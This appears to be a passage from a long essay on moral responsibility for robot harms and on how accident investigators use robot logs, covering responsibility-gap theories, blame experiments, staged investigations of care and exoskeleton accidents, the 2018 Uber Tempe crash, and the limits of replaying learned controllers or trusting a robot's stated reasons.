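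He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. I think this comparison partly undermines his conclusion. We condemn a commander who arms children partly because he has left life-and-death decisions to people who can't answer for them. He may not be guilty of each killing as if he had ordered it, but he is certainly guilty of something. Similarly, a care home could be to blame for leaving a confused resident alone with a talking robot, even if nobody is to blame for the particular sentence that upset her.

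Putting a person in charge of the final decision may not settle who is responsible for it. Sparrow points out that a pilot who approves an attack may be relying on a computer to tell friend from foe. A nurse could be in a similar position if the robot tells her that the resident has taken the tablets and she decides not to check. The decision is hers, but how much we blame her should depend on whether she had reason to doubt the robot and time to visit the room.

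### Robots as tools

In 2010 a group brought together by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds research in Britain, wrote five principles for people who design, build and use robots. The second, as published in *Principles of Robotics* (2016), begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The fifth, as given in plain language in History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots*, is that it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

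Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist in the group, defended the same view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people own robots completely and determine what they do, either directly or by deciding how they acquire their intelligence. The last part answers Matthias, because whoever let the dog experiment with its gait decided how it would learn. The argument for treating robots as tools goes roughly like this:

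1. A robot is a manufactured thing that people own and use for their own purposes.
2. Manufactured things can't be responsible agents.
3. People decide what a robot is for, how it acquires its behaviour, where it works and when to switch it off.
4. So people are responsible for what it does.

It follows from the premises that the robot can't be blamed and that people made decisions that led to the harm, but not that any of those decisions was wrong. If the designers tested the care robot well and the home supervised it sensibly, the family might find that the legally responsible person did nothing to deserve blame. It is still useful to have someone to ask, such as the responsible person named in an ethical black box.

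Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if humans are responsible and robots aren't, as the second principle says, then using robots replaces responsible agents with machines that can't be responsible. When a nurse handed out the tablets, she was in the room to notice that a refusal was unusual and could answer for what she did next. Once a robot takes over, the home has to assign that duty to someone else, such as a manager, who needs the time, authority and information to supervise the robot. Sharkey, in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, commends the principle for making humans accept responsibility, but thinks it raises further legal and moral questions.

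In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. But complexity does make responsibility harder to ascribe after something goes wrong, a point for which the encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites her earlier work with Thomas Powers.

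Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous military robot does. The director of the care home could do the same for the medicine robot. The family would then have someone accountable for any accident, who would have to explain it and perhaps resign, but signing wouldn't put her at fault. The signer needs high standing because otherwise the home could get its most junior employee to sign.

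### One gap, four gaps or none

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Both the pessimists, who want to restrict or ban autonomous machines, and the optimists, who want to bridge the gap, assume that it does. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of machine. On this view, we have many ways of responding to a wrong. The family could demand an explanation from the manufacturer, insist that it correct the robot, or stop trusting the home, even if they can't show that any individual controlled the choice.

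This is a sensible description of what people do, but Matthias could accept all of it. He asked whether anybody deserves blame for the robot's action, and being able to demand an explanation doesn't answer that. So part of the dispute is about how much "responsibility" should cover.

Another way to play down the gap is to accept it but deny that it matters. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses Simpson and Müller's version of this argument. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and we accept this if people took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept some gaps with robots if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible.

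Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the argument comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers have a fairly good idea of what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people are still arguing about what it means for a machine whose behaviour depends on several companies, its training data and its users. I find this objection convincing for a companion robot that uses a language model, but much less so for a metal leg that kicks near children, where reasonable care plainly includes a barrier.

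They themselves divide the problem into four:

| Gap | What is missing | How it might appear in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but a learned controller sent the robot away for a reason that nobody could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A nurse relied on the robot's report and can't say what the report was based on |
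| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | The local council chose the robot, but only a private supplier knows how it works |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | An engineer checked that the reminders were on time and never thought about refusals |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that these gaps have different causes, so a remedy for one may leave the others open. Better explanations from the software might help the nurse but wouldn't motivate the engineer. Requiring the maker to pay would compensate the family but wouldn't help the council understand how the robot works. Gaps can also arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long caused harms to which so many people each contributed a little that nobody seemed to be to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.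 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits what people are able to do.

The division is useful, but the fourth gap is a different kind of problem from the robot dog. If the engineer had a duty to think about refusals and ignored it, the family can blame her. Calling this a responsibility gap makes her failure sound like a property of the technology. If she didn't know the duty was hers, her managers should have told her, and the family can blame them.

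### Answering to the person affected

Coeckelbergh asks who is responsible and to whom. Following Aristotle, he holds that people are responsible only if they were in control of the action and knew what they were doing, which includes knowing the instrument they were using. For example, a judge who follows the advice of a program she can't explain doesn't fully know what she is doing.

He also argues that someone affected by a decision can rightly ask "Why?", and that a responsible person has to be able to reply. Only people can really give reasons, so the duty can't pass to the robot, however well it talks. Anyone who develops or uses such a machine should therefore understand it well enough to answer the people it affects. If they can't, they have failed those people, even if they meant no harm.

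Asking who must answer for the robot's choice has a practical advantage over asking who controlled the robot at 9:02. The director of the care home can't say the question doesn't concern her, because she chose the robot and the resident has to live with it. But she might explain exactly what happened and why everyone had acted reasonably, leaving the family with an explanation but nobody to blame. The family might also need less technical detail than engineers do. Coeckelbergh asks only for enough transparency for people to explain what others want and need to know. "We put the rule about refusals first because residents complained about being pestered" could be a better answer than a list of network weights.

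He also warns that an accident can involve "many things" as well as many hands. A self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and he lists the software developers, the car manufacturer, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state regulator as parties who might be responsible. In other accidents the cause may be a faulty sensor, or the way the sensor and the software interact. Some of the people involved may have reason to misrepresent what they did. If nobody can trace this history because no record exists, he says, attributing responsibility is a problem.

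### What a record would change

When evidence is missing, someone may have been to blame without anyone knowing who. This differs from the problem Matthias describes, in which nobody was to blame, but an outside observer can't tell the two apart.

Suppose we can blame a person for an incident only if she could have foreseen that kind of harm (*K*) and could have prevented it (*C*). In symbols,

blame is fair only if *K* and *C*,

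and both have to be true before the harm happens. A record helps investigators find out afterwards whether they were true. It can't make them true, because it can't give a programmer foresight that she didn't have or an operator control that the software never gave him.

For the care robot, the log might lead to quite different conclusions:

| What the log shows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The tree worked as written and the refusal branch came first | Somebody chose that order and had time to think about it. Whether they were careless depends on what they knew about missed doses. |
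| A remote operator pressed "withdraw" | The operator made the choice, unless her screen failed to tell her that a dose was due. |
| The robot mistook the television for a refusal, for the first time ever | Perhaps nobody is to blame, if the developers had tested it properly with background noise. |
| The same mistake appears in 12 earlier logs | The company could have known, so it can no longer call the error unforeseeable. |

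A record can therefore help identify who was responsible when no one seemed to be, but it can also make responsibility harder to assign. If a log in Xiangyang had shown that the software started the kick without a command, it would have cleared the operator and might have left the girl's family further from finding someone at fault.

The last row of the table shows how records can make gaps rarer over time. After the first collision, the maker of the robot dog may honestly say that it didn't expect the dog to gallop. If it learns from the log that the dog gallops to save power, it can't honestly say that after a second collision. This works only if someone reads the logs, so a company has a reason not to read them. But a company that could easily have read them and preferred not to know is to blame for its ignorance, so that ignorance shouldn't excuse it.

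### Whom people blame

The person who gets blamed for a failure may not be the one who deserves it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one form of this a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure that wasn't entirely under their control, and so protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her study, which Winfield and colleagues cite, examines serious accidents in aviation, the nuclear industry and autonomous vehicles.

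One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light in the control room led the operators to think that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Leaving the light out of the account makes it easier to blame the operators for not noticing that the valve was still open. In a robot, the ethical black box would record this difference because it has separate fields for commanded and actual motor values.

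Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The trainee in Xiangyang might be another example, though he may also have made the mistake the museum says he made. Even if he did, other people decided to put a trainee at the controls and run the show without a barrier, and an account that stops at "operator error" leaves them out.

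Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, in *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), began with observations of a delivery robot in a hospital, then ran a two-by-two experiment in which the robot was either more or less autonomous and either explained its behaviour or didn't. They measured how much credit and blame participants gave to the robot, themselves and the other participants. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of both and gave themselves and one another less. When the robot explained itself, they blamed the other participants less but didn't blame the robot less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

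If this carries over to workplaces, autonomy and explanation could both protect the person next to the robot from blame, which would be a reason to doubt that operators are always the ones held responsible. But the participants were judging people they had just worked with on a task. Unlike them, a museum has a reputation to protect, which gives it a motive to blame its operator.

In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. At the end, each student played a game and could win $20 by finding enough objects. Robovie miscounted the objects and told the students they had lost. In interviews afterward, 65% of the students attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. On average, they held it less accountable than they would have held a person,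 but more accountable than a vending machine.

With 40 people, the 65% is quite uncertain. The standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.075,

so a rough 95% interval runs from 50% to 80%. It would be safer to say that a good many students held the robot accountable than that most did. More importantly, a hidden person was operating Robovie. The students were blaming a robot for a mistake that the researchers had planned, so what mattered was whether it seemed to choose, not whether it did.

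Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2021), in *Attributing Blame to Robots*, used written scenarios instead. Participants read about teams of humans and robots that failed at a task, then divided the blame between the human, the robot and the circumstances. They generally blamed the human most, the robot next and the circumstances least. A robot described as non-autonomous got almost as little blame as the circumstances, while one described as autonomous got almost as much as the human.

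All three studies suggest that people treat robots as something between a person and an appliance. Kim and Hinds, and Furlough and colleagues, also found that people shift blame towards the robot as it appears more autonomous. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, reports consistent preliminary findings from interviews with investigators, who said that people compare social robots to living things and may call one shy or say that it behaved oddly. A flight crew would be unlikely to describe a flight control system in this way. Thinking of a robot like this can also affect what witnesses do, since someone who thinks that the robot "didn't want" her to come closer may step back.

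### From the experiments to Urumqi

The researchers in these studies controlled how autonomous the robot seemed, but in Urumqi people disagree about how autonomous it was. If people blame a robot more when they think it acted alone, the park's visitors could reach opposite verdicts even if they share the same view of responsibility, because some of them heard that the man in charge was operating it.

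The stakes also differed. A parent whose child has lost four teeth is likely to be angrier than someone who has lost $20 in a game, and to spend longer looking for someone to blame. She may also learn more over time, while readers of a short scenario judge from the few facts they are given and can't ask for others, such as who trained the operator.

We can learn even less from the experiments about how people blame manufacturers. The participants in Furlough and colleagues' study divided the blame among the human on the team, the robot and the circumstances, so they couldn't separately blame the company that made the robot. Someone who thought its engineers had done a bad job would probably have blamed the robot. People talk about ordinary products in the same way, and a man who says his car's brakes nearly killed him can still hold the carmaker responsible.

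Blaming the robot could still help the maker or the venue. The Urumqi park's apology videos and the Saratov shop's joking post both presented the robot as a naughty character, and people who are angry with a character are less likely to ask about safety barriers. Bryson warned in 2010 that treating robots as human would encourage people to assign responsibility badly. The warning is plausible, but it needs to be tested in a study where people can also blame the companies.

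For such a test, researchers could show people a video like the one from Urumqi and ask them to rate the blame of the operator, the park, the manufacturer and the robot separately, so that blaming one doesn't automatically reduce the blame for the others. Half of the participants would see only the video. The other half would also see a log, with some logs showing that the operator had pressed the button and others that the software had started the kick. If the ratings hardly differed between the two logs, a record of who chose the kick would do little to protect an innocent operator from public blame, however much it helped investigators.

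## Whether investigators can find out what the robot did and why

A log that shows who started a kick answers only one question about the incident. When the resident's family ask why the care robot withdrew, they could be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

They may be asking about the **cause**, the event or part that made the difference between the resident getting her medicine and missing it. Investigators look for causes with the counterfactual test that Winfield and colleagues applied to Rose's fall. The cause may be outside the robot, such as a rota that left nobody to check on missed doses.

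Investigators may be asking about the **selection**, meaning which action the controller chose, from which options and on which inputs. For example, the controller might have chosen to withdraw, rather than repeat the reminder or call staff, because the speech recogniser had output "leave me alone" and it was before ten o'clock.

Or they may be asking about the **computation**, meaning why a trained model turned those inputs into that output. If a neural network scored withdrawing at 0.45 and calling staff at 0.30, they might want to know whether her words, her tone or the dim light made withdrawing score higher.

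Investigators can know exactly which action the robot selected and still be wrong about what caused the incident. Suppose the robot decided not to call staff, but a nurse looked in at 9:05 anyway and forgot the tablets. The robot's decision then made no difference. Investigators can also find a cause when the robot selected nothing, as with the broken link in Rose's flat.

### What each controller has to log

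For controllers that people write by hand, anyone who knows the inputs can work out the selection from the program, so there is no separate computation to explain. Trained models are different:

| Controller | What the log needs to show the selection | How investigators could explain the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Which script was running and when each line started | Read the script |
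| State machine | The state, the event and the version of the table | Read the row for that state and event |
| Behaviour tree | Which conditions were true at that tick, and the version of the tree | Follow the branches in order |
| Planner | The facts in its memory, the goal, the action descriptions and the resulting plan | Run the search again |
| Trained network | The exact inputs, the version of the weights, the score of each option and any random draw | Run a saved copy with altered inputs |
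| Language model | All the text supplied, the model's version and settings, the words it produced and any command that followed | Run a saved copy with altered text |
| Vision-language-action model | The camera images, the instruction and the resulting movements | Run a saved copy with altered images or instructions |
| Remote operator | The command, its time and sender, and what the operator's screen showed | Ask the operator |

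The amount of data needed to reconstruct a decision varies enormously. The care robot's behaviour tree has three true-or-false conditions, so three bits per tick and a version number are enough to reconstruct which branch it took. Reconstructing a single reply from a language model may take pages of text. None of these logs is enough to establish the cause of an incident, because the three bits could record "refused" when the resident had only coughed.

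Some designs make the robot's choice of action easier to explain by separating ethical rules from the rest of the software. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which a program holds a ranked list of principles. Other software labels each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the program picks the action whose violations matter least. If the care robot ranked "prevent harm" above "respect her wishes", and calling staff violated neither, it should have called staff. If it withdrew instead, investigators would probably find from the log of labels that the labelling software had overlooked the danger of a missed dose.

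Charisi and colleagues, including Winfield and Matthias, expect that a recorder of these internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made an incorrect decision. That expectation is reasonable for the ranking but too strong if a trained network produced the labels, because investigators would then have to explain why the network missed the danger.

### Staged accidents with a care robot and a toy

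The group behind the ethical black box has tried out its methods on three staged accidents. The research project's website, RoboTIPS (2025), describes the first two. Volunteers play the victim and the witnesses. Only the volunteer playing the victim knows the whole story beforehand, so the others discover the accident as real witnesses would. The investigators arrive afterwards, knowing only the type of robot involved, and their investigation is unscripted.

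The team first acted out Rose's fall in a pilot in April 2022, using a Pepper robot. All the volunteers were men, so Rose was renamed Ross. Two Oxford researchers inspected the scene and the robot's log and interviewed Ross, his neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager. Winfield (2022), in *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation*, reports that the testimony was "not always reliable" but that the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. He withheld the detailed findings because he wanted to repeat the mock accident with people who hadn't read them.

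The team did so in July 2022, with five new volunteers and two investigators who were experts in accident investigation and robot safety. These investigators also correctly identified the robot's part in the incident, but Pepper was following a predefined behaviour, so they were looking for something a programmer had already decided. The result supports using a log to find out what a scripted robot did, but we don't know how well the investigators would have done with a robot whose choices weren't scripted.

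The second accident, in June 2023, involved psychological harm. A young girl's attachment to a robotic dog had become addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed how the dog behaved. The team acted out only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators found out from the testimony and the log what had made the dog misbehave.

This is encouraging, because a virus is hard to spot from a witness's description of a toy acting strangely. But finding the virus doesn't establish how much of the girl's distress it caused. She might have become addicted even if the dog had worked perfectly, and its log can't show how she would have felt in that case.

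The project has also studied witnesses without staging a physical accident. *Role-play as responsible robotics* describes interviews in which participants imagine finding an injured person near a robot that may have malfunctioned. They decide what to do, then describe what they noticed and what they think happened. This could help investigators learn how people mix observation with speculation, a danger in all these cases.

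### The exoskeleton accident

The third staged accident, held at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory on 21 February 2024, has the fullest published account. It involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms to help with lifting. The roles were Paul, who wore it; Mike, his co-worker and supervisor; a second supervisor; a senior manager; a paramedic; and an expert from the manufacturer.

In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle in a warehouse, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

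The recorder saved 12 values once a second:

- four readings from sensors that detect activity in the biceps and triceps of both arms
- two decision signals, which switch the left and right elbow motors on
- the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

On the day, an unplanned fault kept the recorder from capturing any muscle-sensor data, so the two investigators had an incomplete log, as real investigators often might.

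#### Who pushed whom

The log recorded no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. Without the muscle readings, the investigators couldn't be confident of this, and they couldn't tell whether Mike had simply tripped. Winfield and colleagues rate their confidence about the scuffle as low, though they called it "reasonable" in what appears to be an earlier draft of the paper. Neither rating comes from a measurement, so little can be read into the difference, but "low" fits the evidence better.

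Even a complete log might not have cleared Paul. A recorder that takes one reading every second has only a 50% chance of taking one during a half-second shove. He could also have pushed with his shoulder or whole body while his elbows stayed still.

#### What the zeros meant

The investigators were much more confident about the falling box. At the time of the accident, all the values in the log went to zero, which Winfield and colleagues call "clear and unambiguous evidence" that the exoskeleton had lost power. The conclusion was correct, since the team had planned the power cut as part of the scenario (and carried it out while Paul wasn't moving a box).

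The zeros are less clear than that. The exoskeleton sent its data over Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them, so a broken connection or a fault in the recorder might also have filled the log with zeros. Winfield and colleagues accept this later in the same paper, where they recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. A motor that loses power doesn't cool to zero within a second, so the temperature zeros can't have been measurements and meant only that no data had arrived.

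Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, makes the point more exactly:

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence | power loss) / *P*(evidence | data failure).

If both failures fill the log with zeros, the fraction is 1 and the zeros don't favour either. The witnesses' testimony favours a power loss, because in the story the paramedic can't move Paul's arm in the stiff exoskeleton. If, for illustration, a stiff frame is 90% likely after a power loss but 10% likely when just the data connection fails, the fraction is 9 and the odds move strongly towards a power loss. The log and the testimony together therefore justified the investigators' high confidence.

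A heartbeat sent over the same Bluetooth connection would stop whether the exoskeleton failed or the connection dropped, so it would not help investigators tell which had happened. The exoskeleton would need to save the heartbeat itself, or the laptop would need to record separately whether it was still connected.

#### What the staged accidents test

The exoskeleton chose very little for itself. The wearer's muscles signalled a movement, and the software decided whether to switch on the elbow motors. The investigation was therefore a good test of whether investigators could find a cause, but not of whether they could explain why a robot selected an action, let alone the computation behind that selection. The investigators found the power loss but not why the power failed, which a real team would also have had to ask.

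The investigators, who had no exoskeleton expert on their team, found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand and wanted a tool to plot or replay them. They interviewed the witnesses before looking at the log, and afterwards thought the reverse order might have led to better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete, so reading it first could bias the interviews. To avoid some of that bias, one investigator could read the log while another interviews the witnesses without having seen it.

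The three investigations can't show how often this process works. Even if investigators succeeded only half the time, three successes in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, and the investigation of the scuffle was at best a partial success. According to Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, the same man, Carl Macrae, led all three. He is an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare and co-wrote the 2020 framework that the exercises were testing, so a care home manager might do worse. To measure what the recorder adds, the team could give several groups of investigators the same accident and let only half the groups see the log.

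### What the log revealed in Tempe

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a better test of whether recorded decisions can explain a machine's behaviour. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

A bystander would have seen the car reach her with little sign of braking. A video would be consistent with sensors that never detected her, brakes that failed, or software that detected her but misjudged where she was going. The recorded data distinguished between these possibilities, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the data to work out how the software had interpreted her at each moment. Most of this timeline comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, but the entry at 1.2 seconds comes from WNYC's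 *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
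| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

She was walking across the road the whole time. The software normally used an object's earlier positions, along with a "goal" that depended on its type, to predict where it would go. Whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as something that had just appeared and wasn't moving. If it classified her the same way twice in a row, it assumed she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. So it kept detecting her while predicting that she would stay out of the way.

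A little arithmetic shows how much this mattered. At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the car was roughly 112 metres away when its radar first detected her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². Even if the brakes had reached that limit at once, stopping would have taken

*v*²/2*a* = 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres.

The car therefore had nearly four times the distance it needed. With 1.2 seconds left, it was about 24 metres away. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. If the car couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limit, it was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

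#### More than one cause

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a different probable cause: the woman supervising the car from the driver's seat had been distracted by her phone. The evidence was video from a camera facing into the car, which showed her looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

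Both explanations pass the counterfactual test, since a supervisor who watched the road would probably have braked, and software that kept track of Herzberg's movement might have too. The NTSB also criticised Uber for disabling Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Investigators still needed the camera, but the software's recorded states revealed a cause that no camera could. Without those records, the supervisor's phone might have seemed to explain the whole crash, even though Uber's other Volvos of the same model were running the same system.

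Finding the flaw also led Uber to fix it by changing how the software used an object's earlier positions. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. At that speed, the car would have been at least 80 metres away, with ample room to stop. This is Uber's claim about its own repair, and ideally investigators would check it by running both versions on the recorded sensor data.

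#### How far this carries over to social robots

The investigators could identify the flaw by reconstructing the selection, without explaining the computation that made the software take Herzberg for a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next. That is good news for anyone investigating a robot with a neural network, because the most useful repair may be in the ordinary software around the network.

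The investigation was easier because the car was a test vehicle, whose developers recorded a great deal and regularly reviewed the recordings, and because Uber gave the NTSB a summary and a playback of the data. A shop that uses a robot to attract customers may have nothing similar to hand over.

The software also worked in separate steps, classifying an object, predicting its path and then planning the car's movement, so there were labels such as "bicycle" to record. A vision-language-action model that turns camera images directly into arm movements may have no such labels. Its log could show a resident raising her hand and the arm pushing a cup towards her, but nothing to show whether the model had detected her refusal.

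### Replaying a learned controller

When there are no labels to read, investigators can run the model again. A trained model's output depends on three things:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*, *r*),

where *x* is the input, *w* the weights and *r* any random draw. With all three, and a computer that does the arithmetic in the same way, a rerun should give the same output. If something is missing, it may not.

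The random draw is the easiest thing to forget. Suppose the care robot treats its network's scores as probabilities and withdraws 45% of the time, calls staff 30% of the time and repeats the reminder 25% of the time. A single rerun with the recorded inputs would fail to match the original action more often than not, even if the log is accurate. An investigator who runs it once and gets a different action, such as "call staff", might wrongly suspect that someone has altered the log.

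A hundred reruns would be much more informative. They should produce about 45 withdrawals, with a standard error of

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

so anything from about 35 to 55 would be unsurprising. The investigator then knows that the withdrawal was neither a freak event nor inevitable. For preventing the next missed dose, this may be more useful than reproducing the exact choice made at 9:02.

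Some models always take the highest-scoring option instead of drawing at random, but reruns can still differ. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how a server groups requests. The differences are tiny and matter only when two options have nearly equal scores. But a language model produces each word based on the words before it, so one different word early on can lead to a quite different reply.

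The weights can also become unavailable. If the care robot's language model runs on a supplier's servers and the supplier replaces it a month later, the home may have a perfect transcript but no longer have access to the model that produced it. A rerun also requires the same inputs the model received. The draft recorder standard suggests saving a picture every ten seconds, which is not enough to rerun a controller that used several pictures a second.

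Replay has another limit when the robot moves, because each movement changes what the robot senses next. Investigators can feed in the recorded images and see whether a new version of the software would have stopped the arm sooner. But once the new version does something different, the rest of the recording no longer applies, because the resident would have reacted differently too. From then on they need a simulation of the robot, the room and the resident, and their conclusion is only as reliable as that simulation. Uber's claim about Tempe is easier to check in this respect, since the recording remains valid until the new software starts to brake.

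#### Changing one input at a time

Reruns can also help explain the computation. Investigators can change one input, keep the rest fixed and see whether the output changes, even if they don't understand the model's weights. Suppose the robot withdraws in 45 of 100 reruns with the original inputs, in 44 when they brighten the picture, and in 12 when they remove the television noise. The noise then made the robot much more likely to withdraw, while brightening the picture had almost no effect.

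The method works less well when the effect of one input depends on others. Removing the television might have no effect when the resident is hoarse but a large effect when she isn't. Testing every combination of 20 features, each present or absent, would take 2²⁰ experiments, or more than a million. Investigators would have to choose which ones to run, and they might leave out the ones that matter.

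Any explanation short enough for the family to follow will also leave things out. Charisi and colleagues point out that a complex system may weigh a million features, while a readable explanation mentions only the few most important. Take the simplest case, in which the score for withdrawing is a sum,

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

If the ten largest terms add 0.5 to the score and the other million together add 1.5, an explanation that lists only the top ten accounts for a quarter of the score. Real networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so investigators usually can't divide the score even this way.

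Accident investigators can explain a complex robot's action in a way that is both readable and true, although Charisi and colleagues conclude that a readable explanation of a sufficiently complex system must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". "It mistook the television for her voice" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but if removing the television reliably changes the robot's action, the explanation is true and the home can use it to decide what to fix.

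### Whether a robot's stated reasons are its real ones

Asking the robot would be much quicker. Charisi and colleagues propose a "Why did you do that?" button for care robots, which would make the robot explain its last action aloud. They expect this to be fairly easy for a robot with a fixed set of responses and harder for one that learns. They also suggest letting people ask what the robot would do in an imagined situation, which is possible if the robot already simulates the results of its actions before choosing one. Investigators could then play back the simulation from the moments before an accident to see which alternatives the robot had considered.

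How far to trust the answer depends on where the words come from, and a listener can't tell this from the sentence alone. The care robot might reply, "I left because you asked me to." There are at least three ways it could have produced this:

- The behaviour tree reached the refusal branch, and a programmer attached this sentence to that branch. The explanation is then reliable about the selection, as long as nobody has since changed the branch without changing the sentence.
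- Software looked up "0007:resident refused" in the log and turned it into a sentence. The explanation is as good as the log entry, provided that the software read the right entry and added nothing to it.
- A language model received the question and a transcript and generated a plausible reply. Nothing in this process requires the words to match whatever made the robot leave.

When a language model explains a robot's action, it generates a new output, though people tend to picture it looking back at its own decision. Even if the same model chose the action, the explanation comes from a new computation with a different input. The model computes likely words from the text it has been given, and "because you asked me to" is likely to follow a transcript in which someone says "leave me alone". If the robot had in fact left because its battery was low, but the text did not include the battery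 level, the model could hardly have mentioned it.

Explanations written before the action aren't automatically reliable either. Developers can have a language model produce reasoning and then a command, and the log will show both in that order. The reasoning may have influenced the command, since it was part of the text from which the model produced it, but the model might also have produced the same command after almost any reasoning.

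Investigators can test a robot's stated reason as they would any other causal claim. If the robot says it left because the resident refused, they can rerun the model on the recorded input with and without the refusal. If the model chooses to leave in 45 of 100 reruns with the refusal and 43 of 100 without it, the stated reason is probably wrong. A drop to 5 of 100 without the refusal would strongly support the stated reason, though other inputs may also have contributed. Investigators can also delete or rewrite the model's written reasoning before the model produces the command, to see whether the reasoning had any effect.

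An explanation drawn from a log needs a different check, because the log may be wrong or incomplete. In Rose's case, even an accurate summary of every entry would have left out the disinfectant. A summary that added a plausible guess, such as "my sensors were worn out", would have sounded more complete but misled the investigators.

### Robots as witnesses

After some accidents, there will be no one to ask except the robot. Salvini and colleagues discuss whether robots that can describe events should act as witnesses. Their examples include an elderly person who lives alone and is found unconscious beside a care robot that is behaving erratically, and a delivery robot that happens to be near the scene of a crime.

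A robot can't testify, because it isn't a legal person. But a court could accept its spoken or written account as evidence, much as it might accept a printout, and would then have to decide how reliable the account was. Salvini and colleagues describe the account as another way of presenting the robot's stored data.

They cite a survey about the "Molly problem", in which a self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly and there are no eyewitnesses. Of the respondents, 73% expected the law to prohibit driving by software that couldn't recall the event, 12% didn't and 15% were unsure. This shows strong support for keeping records, but it doesn't show that people want a vehicle to give evidence in sentences, because an ordinary log could hold most of what respondents wanted stored, such as the time and place of the collision and when the vehicle detected a human.

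A talking robot has the advantage that more people can question it. The resident's daughter may not be able to read a file of decision codes, but she can ask it whether her mother said anything before it left. A robot's stored data also don't fade as a person's memory does. Human witnesses can be unreliable even about whether they saw a robot. Salvini and colleagues mention research by Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds lifelike androids, in which people who saw one for about two seconds couldn't tell that it wasn't human.

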